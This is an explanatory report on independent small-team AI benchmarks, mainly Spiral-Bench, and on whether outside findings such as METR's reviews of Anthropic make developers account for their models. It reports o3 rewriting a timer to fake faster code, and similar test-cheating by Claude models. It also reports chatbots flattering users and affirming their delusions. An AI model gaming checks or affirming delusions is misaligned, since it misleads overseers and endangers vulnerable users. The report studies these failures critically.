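# Independent small-team benchmarks as a check on frontier AI developers

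## What are independent small-team benchmarks, and how could they hold a developer to account?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, programming jobs or whole conversations. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run benchmarks on their own products and publish the results at release. Outsiders run them too, since anyone who can pay for access to a model can test it, and some public tests come from one person working alone. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023), which Samuel Paech wrote alone, describes a test of emotional intelligence in which a model predicts how strongly the characters in a dialogue will feel certain emotions. By 2025 Paech was running a website, also called EQ-Bench, with tests of creative writing, humour and diplomacy alongside the original.

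Most outside testing goes through an API, a paid programming interface that lets a script send prompts to the developer's servers and collect the replies. A tester can send thousands of questions this way overnight. But ordinary users use the same models in an app or on a website, where the developer may add hidden instructions and filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that ChatGPT behaved quite differently there than it did through the API.

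A model's score also depends on the test setup, which includes the prompts, tools, software and limits under which a tester runs the model. Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 got 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch's staff attribute the gap to differences in settings but can't say which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or their temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are). Answer formatting alone can also lower a score. Yi-34B-Chat, an older Chinese model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing would earn 25%, because it kept writing its answers in a form the scoring software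 rejected.

Software can mark a multiple-choice answer by matching letters and a computer program by running it, but a conversation has to be read. Human readers are slow and expensive, so many testers use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's answers. In the third version of EQ-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read pairs of replies to the same prompt and compared them on eight aspects of emotional intelligence. A statistical formula called Bradley–Terry then turned the wins and losses into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a model with rating R₁ beats one with rating R₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a 400-point lead means a 10 in 11 chance of winning. These ratings only compare models with each other, so they would not change if every model became more tactful by the same amount.

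A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score, and the top model varies from one leaderboard to another. In late 2025, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the non-profit's text and vision leaderboards but trailed other frontier models on safety. Some leaderboards combine many tests into one score. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first in April on its Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*.

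Developers report tests of a model in a document called a system card, which they usually release with the model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for instance, came out with GPT-5.2 that December and covers the model's training data and safety measures. A large part of the case for having somebody else run some tests is that the company decides which ones go into its system card.

### Small and independent, by degrees

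An independent small-team benchmark is one that a single person or a small group builds and runs, without any AI developer owning or directing it. Team size and independence are both matters of degree.

The number of people working on a benchmark is a better measure of team size than the institution's headcount, because an institution with dozens of staff can leave a benchmark mostly to one engineer. For example, MirrorCode, in which models must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, comes from two well-known organisations, Epoch AI and METR. Yet Tom Adamczewski, who developed it at Epoch, said on the Epoch AI podcast that he was basically the main person on the project with much engineering experience, and that three engineers would have sped it up a lot.

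Independence is harder to define, because everyone who tests frontier models depends on the companies that make them, at least for API access. Epoch gets most of its funding from philanthropic grants but takes commissions for some benchmarks. *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, the home page of the testing company Vals AI, names four search providers as partners in an index that compares search tools. Only ownership by a developer clearly rules out independence. In other cases, it helps to ask whether a developer can choose the test questions, see them early, or stop the tester from publishing.

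Small teams also differ from other testers of AI models, mostly in what they get to see. A developer's internal testers can examine unfinished versions and training records, but they work for the company selling the model. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are publicly funded and test some models before release by agreement with the developers. An embedded evaluator is an outsider to whom a developer gives access to its systems and staff. An auditor in the ordinary commercial sense needs a company's records to check it against criteria fixed in advance. (Academics also use "audit" for probing a system from outside without the company's help, as Kirgis and colleagues did.) A small team normally has none of this access, so it tests models after they go on sale, and it can publish without anyone's permission.

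The table below lists eight testers whose results circulate widely. It groups them roughly by size because headcounts at organisations like these go out of date within months.

| Tester | Size | Legal form | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Paech | One person | Individual | Emotional intelligence, creative writing, reinforcement of delusions |
| Lech Mazur | One person | Individual | Word puzzles, invented facts, strategy games between models |
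| Andon Labs | Small team | Company | Whether AI agents can run a small business over a long period |
| ARC Prize | Small team | Non-profit foundation | Abstract visual puzzles and unfamiliar games |
| Epoch AI | No longer small; has a separate benchmarking team | Non-profit | Mathematics, science, software; also collects others' results |
| METR | No longer small | Non-profit | How long a task, in human working time, a model can complete |
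| Artificial Analysis | No longer small | Company | Composite index of capability, with price and speed |
| Vals AI | No longer a handful of people | Company | Finance, software, cybersecurity and other professional work |

Only Paech and Mazur are clearly small. The last four routinely test new models. Vals AI, for example, had 41 models on its main index by October 2026. Like Paech, all four publish scores that can be compared across rival companies' products.

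### Spiral-Bench from start to finish

In the summer of 2025, newspapers ran a series of stories about people whose long conversations with chatbots had fed delusions. Some were hospitalized, and a few killed themselves. That August, Paech released Spiral-Bench, a test of how readily a model goes along with a user who is losing touch with reality. It is a good example of an independent small-team benchmark because one person built it, it measures something that developers' headline scores leave out, and other researchers have since criticized it in detail.

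Each run starts from 30 opening messages, which Kirgis and colleagues, including Paech, describe in six groups: mania and psychosis, stock "spiral" themes, conspiracies, AI consciousness, theory-building, and general intellectual exploration. A second AI model then plays the user. Paech chose Kimi K2, a model anyone can download, and instructed it to act as a "seeker" who is curious, trusting and easily influenced. Nobody tells the model under test that this is role-play. The two models talk for 20 turns with no script after the opening message, so a model that encourages a strange idea in turn 3 may have to deal with a stranger one in turn 10. Each run produces 600 replies to mark.

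At launch GPT-5 did the marking. It read every reply and looked for nine behaviours. Four of them earn credit:

- contradicting something false or harmful
- lowering the emotional temperature
- moving the talk to safer ground
- suggesting outside help

The other five count against the model:

- flattery
- raising the emotional or narrative stakes
- treating a delusion as true
- claims about being conscious
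- harmful advice

The judge gives each instance a strength from 1 to 3. Software then combines the results into a safety score, which in rough form is

score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ),

where each s runs from 0 to 1 and rises with better behaviour on one criterion, and the weights w add up to 1. For risky behaviours the scale runs in reverse, so more flattery means a lower s. The weights decide how much encouragement of a delusion a model can make up for by recommending a doctor. Somebody has to choose them, and no fact about language models dictates the choice.

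The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported launch scores that covered most of the scale. GPT-5 scored highest, at 87, and OpenAI's o3 also scored above 86. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 came last with 22.4. Paech nicknamed it "the lunatic", and one of its replies advised licking a battery to ground a signal. GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT, told the simulated user, "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." Surprisingly, Claude 4 Sonnet scored below ChatGPT-4o, although its developer markets itself on safety. Paech put the conversations, evaluations and code online so that sceptics could read what each model had written.

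These scores are now out of date. GPT-5 was the judge for a table in which it ranked first, and the leaderboard has since moved to a panel of three judges. They are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a later version of Kimi K2, according to the prediction market page *Which LLM Maker will hold the top Safety Score for Spiral-Bench* on Manifold. Scores from the panel may not be comparable with those from August 2025, even for the same model. By mid-2026 the leaderboard apparently had nothing newer than GPT-5.2. Vals AI was already testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October 2026, but one person with other commitments can easily miss a few generations of models in a year.

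Spiral-Bench tested longer conversations, which was its main addition to the work of larger testers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a much more formal safety benchmark for chatbots, but MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that it uses artificial single prompts and doesn't test sustained interactions. That gap matters if models behave worse as a conversation goes on, and a small experiment from November 2026 suggests they do. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) took delusional claims that a model had affirmed in conversation and showed them to it on their own. The model criticised them correctly, so a single-prompt test would have passed it. When Luthra stepped in mid-conversation and told models to be honest, they pushed back, then drifted into agreement again within a few turns. Most of this work used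 one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

### What it costs

A small benchmark can cost very little apart from salaries. AI4Math, a set of 105 university-level mathematics problems written in Spanish, cost about $1,750 in prizes for the people who wrote the problems and about $290 in computing, mostly API fees, for a total of roughly $2,040. Salaries are the main expense, since AI4Math estimates that three full-time people would need three to four months to repeat the work.

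Benchmarks with short questions and short answers are cheap to run. Costs rise when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. In early 2026, Quesma listed costs for its agent coding benchmark ranging from $7 for Gemini 3 Flash to $84 for Claude Opus 4.5. In autumn 2026, Vals AI reported costs of $15.68 to $32.14 per test on its main index, depending on the model. At those rates, running a hundred tests once on one model costs about $1,600 to $3,200. Careful testers also repeat their runs. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and the AI4Math team found that rankings from a single run were unstable and that a second run removed most of the instability.

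The longest tasks cost far more to run. Adamczewski said that the best models work through hundreds of millions of tokens, or even a billion, on the hardest MirrorCode programs (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). In April 2026, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A billion tokens at the input rate would cost $5,000 before any discount for repeated text, so one attempt at one task could cost more than twice AI4Math's entire cash budget.

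The companies being tested set these prices. OpenAI doubled its price per token with GPT-5.5, but the model used about 40% fewer tokens, and Artificial Analysis found that its index cost about 20% more to run than with GPT-5.4 (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The price of a given level of skill can also fall steeply. On ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize's visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% at $13.62. But models soon master the cheap tests, and the interesting ones get longer, which is a problem for small teams. The host of Epoch's podcast mentioned benchmarks that now cost millions of dollars to build. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thought this was partly an argument for making smaller benchmarks faster and seeing whether they hold up, an approach that suits a one-person team.

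### From a score to an account

On the usual scholarly definition, a bad score on a good test does not yet hold the developer to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) was writing about the European Union, where he thought the word had become a dustbin for good intentions. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

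Several things that look like accountability fail this test. Transparency fails because information can be public without any particular body examining it. A report that an organisation issues at its own discretion also fails, and a system card that no law requires is close to that. Good behaviour fails too. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, the quality of an organisation that acts responsibly, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can call it to account. A developer might fix a fault that Paech exposed purely out of conscientiousness, which would be welcome but would depend on the developer staying conscientious.

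Bovens is less strict on other points. The obligation can be informal. The consequence can be bad publicity, and it only has to be possible. The forum doesn't have to impose it. Ombudsmen and audit chambers often can't enforce anything, but they expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. This is the most promising model for a small tester, which can't impose fines.

Bovens's definition starts once a forum has some conduct to ask about, but with AI models somebody has to establish the conduct first. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a fuller description by the political scientist Johan Olsen, in which accountability also involves establishing facts and applying standards to them. Together, the two accounts give five steps, and Spiral-Bench could fail at any of them: setting a standard, making a finding, getting an audience to notice, demanding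 an answer, and imposing a consequence.

Paech set the benchmark's standard, which treats pushback as good and claims of consciousness as bad. Few would object to this for a user in a manic episode, but it is less obviously right for a novelist or a philosophy student, and some of the opening messages express ordinary intellectual curiosity. DeepSeek could fairly reply that it never promised to meet that standard. That reply is much weaker when a developer has published its own rule against flattering users or endorsing delusions, because the tester then only has to show that the model breaks that rule.

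Within about two weeks of Spiral-Bench's release, another individual, Tim Hua, published a test of the same danger, *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025). Claude 4 Sonnet did quite well on it, unlike on Spiral-Bench. Hua's explanation was that Claude is vulnerable to the particular character Kimi K2 plays in Spiral-Bench but not to the characters in his test. Both results may be right, in which case the weakness Spiral-Bench found is real but narrower than its title suggests. A company that wanted to dismiss the finding could cite the test it preferred.

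Spiral-Bench reached a good audience for a one-person project. A technology news site covered it, Kirgis and colleagues built their own study on its code, and *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) adapted its 20-turn conversations to examine what models assume about their users. But these reporters and researchers can't make a company do anything, and a family choosing a chatbot is unlikely to have seen its results table.

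**The demand for an answer** looks like the weakest part of this kind of accountability. No rule obliged DeepSeek or Anthropic to explain its score to Paech. The only reaction from a frontier developer that The Decoder reported came from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who was surprised at how badly a competitor's model had done. Paech doesn't seem to have wanted a confrontation. He said he hoped the benchmark would help AI labs catch such failures earlier, an offer that labs are free to decline. Courts, however, can compel a reply. Kirgis and colleagues mention legal filings against OpenAI that use the system card for GPT-5 as evidence of inadequate testing. A plaintiff could use a benchmark score in the same way.

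Even a rise in scores would be hard to interpret. OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o before Spiral-Bench existed, and GPT-5 led the table from the start, so Paech's test can't have caused the withdrawal or GPT-5's lead. Developers also face opposing pressure from customers. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI made it friendlier.

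## Have developers changed their models because of outside findings?

Public evidence that a developer changed a model because of an outside finding is rare. In the widest search for it, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for what companies and governments had done about problems that outsiders reported. They could match only 25 of 179 findings of significant risk to a specific and proportionate response that the company had made public. There is even less evidence that one-person benchmarks have led to changes. In one of the clearest cases of a developer changing its public position, Anthropic did so in November 2026 after a review by an evaluator with eleven weeks of access to internal data.

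### How the Belfer Center researchers counted

The researchers drew 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Many findings don't call for any repair, so the researchers kept only the 211 that were adverse, rested on actual tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

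A company response counted only if the company made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly documented the change and explicitly credited the outside finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

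Using the developers' own frameworks as the standard was sensible, since a company can't easily disown what it wrote. But these frameworks deal mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, so findings about flattery or invented facts may never have been counted.

A hobbyist who runs a leaderboard also does not clearly fit among government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The 86% figure pools testers in very different positions, including some who see models before release by agreement with the developer, so it does not measure the failure rate of small teams. Their rate could well be higher, since they usually have nobody inside the company to press for a fix.

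The 154 findings with no documented fix may include some that a company fixed by quietly retraining its model after reading a critical paper. Companies have reasons not to disclose such fixes, because describing a patch can help people get around it, and crediting an outsider could look like an admission in a lawsuit. Nobody outside the companies knows how common this is. Even if developers had silently fixed half of the 154, 77 of the 179 findings (43%) would still have had no fix.

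The study could also overstate the influence of outside findings. A company may credit an outside report for a change it had already planned, and announcing a safeguard doesn't show that the safeguard works. Developers also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study came out in November.

Silent fixes matter less for accountability than for safety. On Bovens's definition, a company that repairs a fault without saying so hasn't accounted for it. Its users may be safer, but the tester can't check the repair or learn whether the test contributed to it. The 86% is therefore a decent measure of how seldom developers answer to outside testers, but a poor one of how often they fix faults.

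The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms modelled on those sectors could make companies respond more consistently. These mechanisms cover access for the tester, a response from the company, a repair, and verification and follow-up of the repair. Today the process usually ends when an AI evaluator publishes an alarming result, because companies don't have to respond.

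### Flattery

The best-known correction of a chatbot's behavior came from users' complaints rather than a benchmark. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because people were posting examples of its flattery. The company later said that its pre-launch checks hadn't included a specific test for flattery. That is a good argument for tests like Paech's Spiral-Bench, which came out that August.

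Outsiders would find it very hard to tell what caused any improvement in models after August 2025. By then, OpenAI had said it would add its own flattery tests, newspapers were reporting deaths, families were suing, and Paech's results were online for anyone to read.

Comparing models' gains on Spiral-Bench and on Hua's test of the same danger, which uses different simulated users, would help a little. If a company had trained its models to do well on Spiral-Bench in particular, they should improve more on that benchmark than on Hua's test. Equal gains would suggest a broader effort to fix the underlying problem, but Paech's finding could still have prompted that effort.

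### Guessing

Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which measures what a model knows and how often it bluffs. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out, the test has 3,000 private questions, which the model answers in its own words. The part that concerns bluffing is the "hallucination rate". If a model answers W questions wrongly and declines to answer D of them, the rate is roughly

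hallucination rate = W / (W + D).

The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of admitting it didn't know. A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a very high rate.

In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining when they couldn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. At least one developer, Google, evidently knows how to build a model that usually declines to answer in such cases.

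The scores alone can't show that Google responded to AA-Omniscience. Google sells AI to businesses that dislike invented facts, which would be reason enough to train a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Better evidence would be a statement from Google naming the test and describing what the company changed, or a sharp fall in the hallucination rate soon after the first results came out.

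The Intelligence Index's weights suggest that it puts only mild pressure on developers to reduce hallucinations. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for the hallucination rate subtracted from 1. If OpenAI cut Astra's hallucination rate from 59% to 4% and changed nothing else, the model would gain 0.05 × (96 − 41) = 2.75 points on a 100-point scale. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that stopped guessing would also get fewer answers right by luck, and accuracy has twice the weight. Astra ranked second on the whole index in November despite its guessing. OpenAI can easily advertise that ranking, while buyers have to look further down the page to find the hallucination rate.

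Developers sometimes cite a small team's benchmark, especially when their model is in the lead. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it mentioned that the model led Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. So Google thought its customers would care about the result. That is some influence, but the announcement doesn't show what Google would have done about a bad score.

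### A rigged timer in OpenAI's system card

Developers sometimes publish unflattering findings by outsiders too. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, it asked the model to make a program run faster. According to ARI's *Reward Hacking* (2025), a briefing from an American advocacy group, o3 instead rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result. OpenAI included the finding in its system card.

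This is better than silence, and it gives customers and journalists something to quote back at the company. But by the Belfer Center's definition, it wouldn't count as a response unless OpenAI had also announced a remedy and credited METR for it.

It would be hard to credit METR with later improvements anyway. Anthropic reported similar cheating in its own system cards for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, so developers were catching this behaviour themselves. Customers were paying for working code, so they also had reason to want the cheating fixed. Faults that developers, outsiders and customers all notice are the most likely to be fixed, but they also make it hardest to tell how much the outsiders contributed.

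### METR and Anthropic's threshold

METR's influence on what Anthropic writes about its models is easier to trace. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March 2026 versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks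 from automated R&D" section* took into account some changes that Anthropic planned. METR agreed with the company's conclusion but still found the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous one. The timing would fit a response to METR, but it would also fit Anthropic changing the threshold because its models were about to cross it.

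Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explained the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than, for example, a faster build-up of computing power.

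According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in the August public version that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, and that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

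No small team could have caught the discrepancy, because it was visible only to someone who had both the public report and the other version.

#### What METR concluded

METR published two reports on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on benchmark scores of unreleased models, training records and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

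Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from benchmarks. Epoch AI designed an index that combines results from many tests into one capability score, and Anthropic keeps an internal version of it. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, scores after October 2025 rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the noise in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

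The benchmark evidence can't show whether Anthropic's figure was above or below 2. METR's staff said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They based their judgement on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

An outside tester who only watches product launches would also date models incorrectly. METR could date each model from the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, including one model the company never sold.

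#### What Anthropic said, and why

Anthropic's public position changed within nine days. On 2 November, three days before METR published, the company amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Yang Liang's report for the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), Anthropic had not yet judged that any current model met the threshold and was still assessing the data.

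On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again. In the new text, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not by what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

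METR may have caused the change, given the timing and how close the new position is to METR's. The amendment of 2 November doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text and so presumably read it before publication. But Anthropic gave its own forecast as the reason, and it had all of METR's data and more. It was also selling shares, and American law makes a company liable for misleading investors when it does so. Even if METR had never visited, Anthropic's lawyers would have had reason to revise a sentence that the data no longer supported.

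Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That could mean METR persuaded him or confirmed what he already thought. Most likely, METR's review led Anthropic to make sooner, and perhaps more firmly, an admission it was already close to making.

Even on that modest reading, METR achieved much more than Paech did with Spiral-Bench. It found a gap between what the company knew and what it told the public. A senior executive replied by name and, whatever the cause, the company revised its statement in a document that carries legal liability. But outsiders can't check METR's work as they can check Paech's. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

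The terms of such reviews also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of another part of the same document. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the November reports, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for going further, by guaranteeing that a developer can't block a finding and by publishing the developer's response. If companies can pull out of a review when the findings are unfavorable, the public record will contain mostly favorable reviews.

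None of this shows that Anthropic changed a model. Yang reports that Anthropic was considering a policy update to preserve human control and had no plans to let Claude design its successors without substantial human oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows these documents closely, is sceptical about thresholds in general. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, he expects that if a model crosses a threshold without visible harm, the company will change or ignore the threshold.

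When an outside finding shows that a company has broken its own rule, rewriting the rule is often cheaper than retraining the model, and there is some precedent for companies weakening their commitments. In July, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies from outside. The same month, Here & Now covered a third-party review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

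### The argument that evaluations do harm

Some of the people most afraid of AI think outside evaluation makes matters worse. They are close to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They criticize specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, along with the UK's AI Security Institute, but much of their criticism would also apply to a hobbyist's leaderboard.

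Critics argue that an evaluation restrains a company only if somebody can make the company act on a bad result. In explaining how its work is supposed to help, Apollo Research assumes that regulations will require independent audits, and will require action when an evaluation raises concerns. The critics reply that no such regulations exist and that, as far as they know, no evaluation has ever blocked or delayed a model. They think the money and talent that go into testing would do more good in a campaign for binding law.

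Leading AI researchers have warned that the technology could cause human extinction. The more original part of the critics' argument is that, given this warning, a company should have to prove its work safe before continuing. Outside evaluation puts the burden of proof on the evaluator instead. The company carries on by default, and an outsider has to show that a particular model is dangerous, with limited time and whatever access the company allows. If the outsider finds nothing, the company can cite the result as reassurance.

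The critics add that evaluators depend on developers for access and often share staff and friends with them, so they may hesitate to embarrass a company.

Casper and his colleagues found one case of binding action among 211 adverse findings. Developers also describe outside testing in terms that suit them. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations provide additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safety measures. Many of those claims are the company's own, so this description gives evaluators more of a role in supporting the company's claims than in inspecting its work. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid open questions about the science and the field's independence. The companies would probably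 be less keen to do so if they expected the findings to embarrass them.

Defenders of evaluations say that evaluators helped bring about existing regulation, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They also point out that in most democracies the burden of proof starts with whoever wants a new law. American drug makers didn't have to show that a medicine was safe until 1938, or that it worked until 1962, and each law followed a disaster. When Congress added the second requirement, an agency with experience judging drugs already existed. Legislatures will likewise find it easier to restrain AI developers if competent testers are already at work, because they can then make compulsory what companies now do voluntarily. The UK AISI similarly argues that repeated government evaluations let a government track capabilities and safeguards over time and adjust its response.

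METR's November reports also fit poorly with the claim that evaluations mainly reassure people. METR called the risk from that summer's models low, which Anthropic could quote to investors. But Cotra called the assessment of research speed the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read it as a sign that time was running out and listed stopping the labs among the options. The assessment is strong material for people campaigning for a ban, and it came from the kind of evaluator that the critics want people to stop funding.

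The two sides disagree most about what would have happened without the testing. The critics are right to want less testing if it replaces regulation, but they are undermining their own cause if it makes regulation easier to introduce. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody can observe how things would have gone if METR's staff had spent the past few years lobbying instead. The Belfer Center's figures show that evaluations seldom bind companies at present, which the critics take as a reason to stop evaluating and Casper and his colleagues take as a reason to add legal duties.

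The complaint about dependence is weaker for small teams, because no company can redact their results. The complaint about the burden of proof still applies in full. GPT-5's score of 87 on Spiral-Bench looks a lot like a pass mark, but nobody has established what score would make a chatbot safe for a person in a manic episode. The UK institute says that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as safe. A one-person leaderboard could easily include the same warning.

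## How do benchmark results reach the public, and what do people make of them?

Developers seldom answer directly to outside testers, but customers, investors and journalists could put pressure on developers if they heard about the results. These groups mostly hear about results through the companies' own launch announcements, public leaderboards and the press, and reporters often take their figures from the announcements.

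### Launch announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, a school mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%. A customer comparing two announcements may therefore find few scores in common.

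Developers also describe the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek and Mistral have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

When companies choose which scores to show, benchmarks can become advertising rather than a check, even if every score is accurate. Suppose five companies have equally good models, so each has a one in five chance of coming first on any test. A company that runs 20 unrelated tests has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of coming first on at least one, and will come first on four on average. It can publish only those four results, and its rivals can do the same with their own wins, so each company's customers will read that its model is the best. Real benchmarks overlap a lot, which makes lucky wins less common than this,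 but companies also have hundreds of tests to choose from.

Baack and his colleagues conclude that benchmarks now work as "narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. They counted announcements and didn't ask companies how they chose their benchmarks, so some of the variety may have an innocent explanation, such as that mathematics tests don't apply to video generators. But none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, harm or safety, and it's hard to see an innocent reason for that. Developers normally put such results in system cards, which the researchers left out because far fewer people read them. A test like Spiral-Bench is therefore very unlikely to reach the public through an announcement.

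Companies don't seem to stop citing a benchmark when mistakes are found in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert questions. It estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in company announcements that year came after the review. About half the year remained at that point, so this doesn't show that companies ignored the criticism, but there is no sign that they cited the exam less because of it.

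Only 0.7% of the benchmarks' authors were independent, while 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. Counting authors understates the contribution of one-person teams, because Paech would count once and Humanity's Last Exam has hundreds of authors. Developers also contribute heavily. They wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they advertised their own models, and just over half of those 36 dated from 2025.

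#### Small-team tests at a launch

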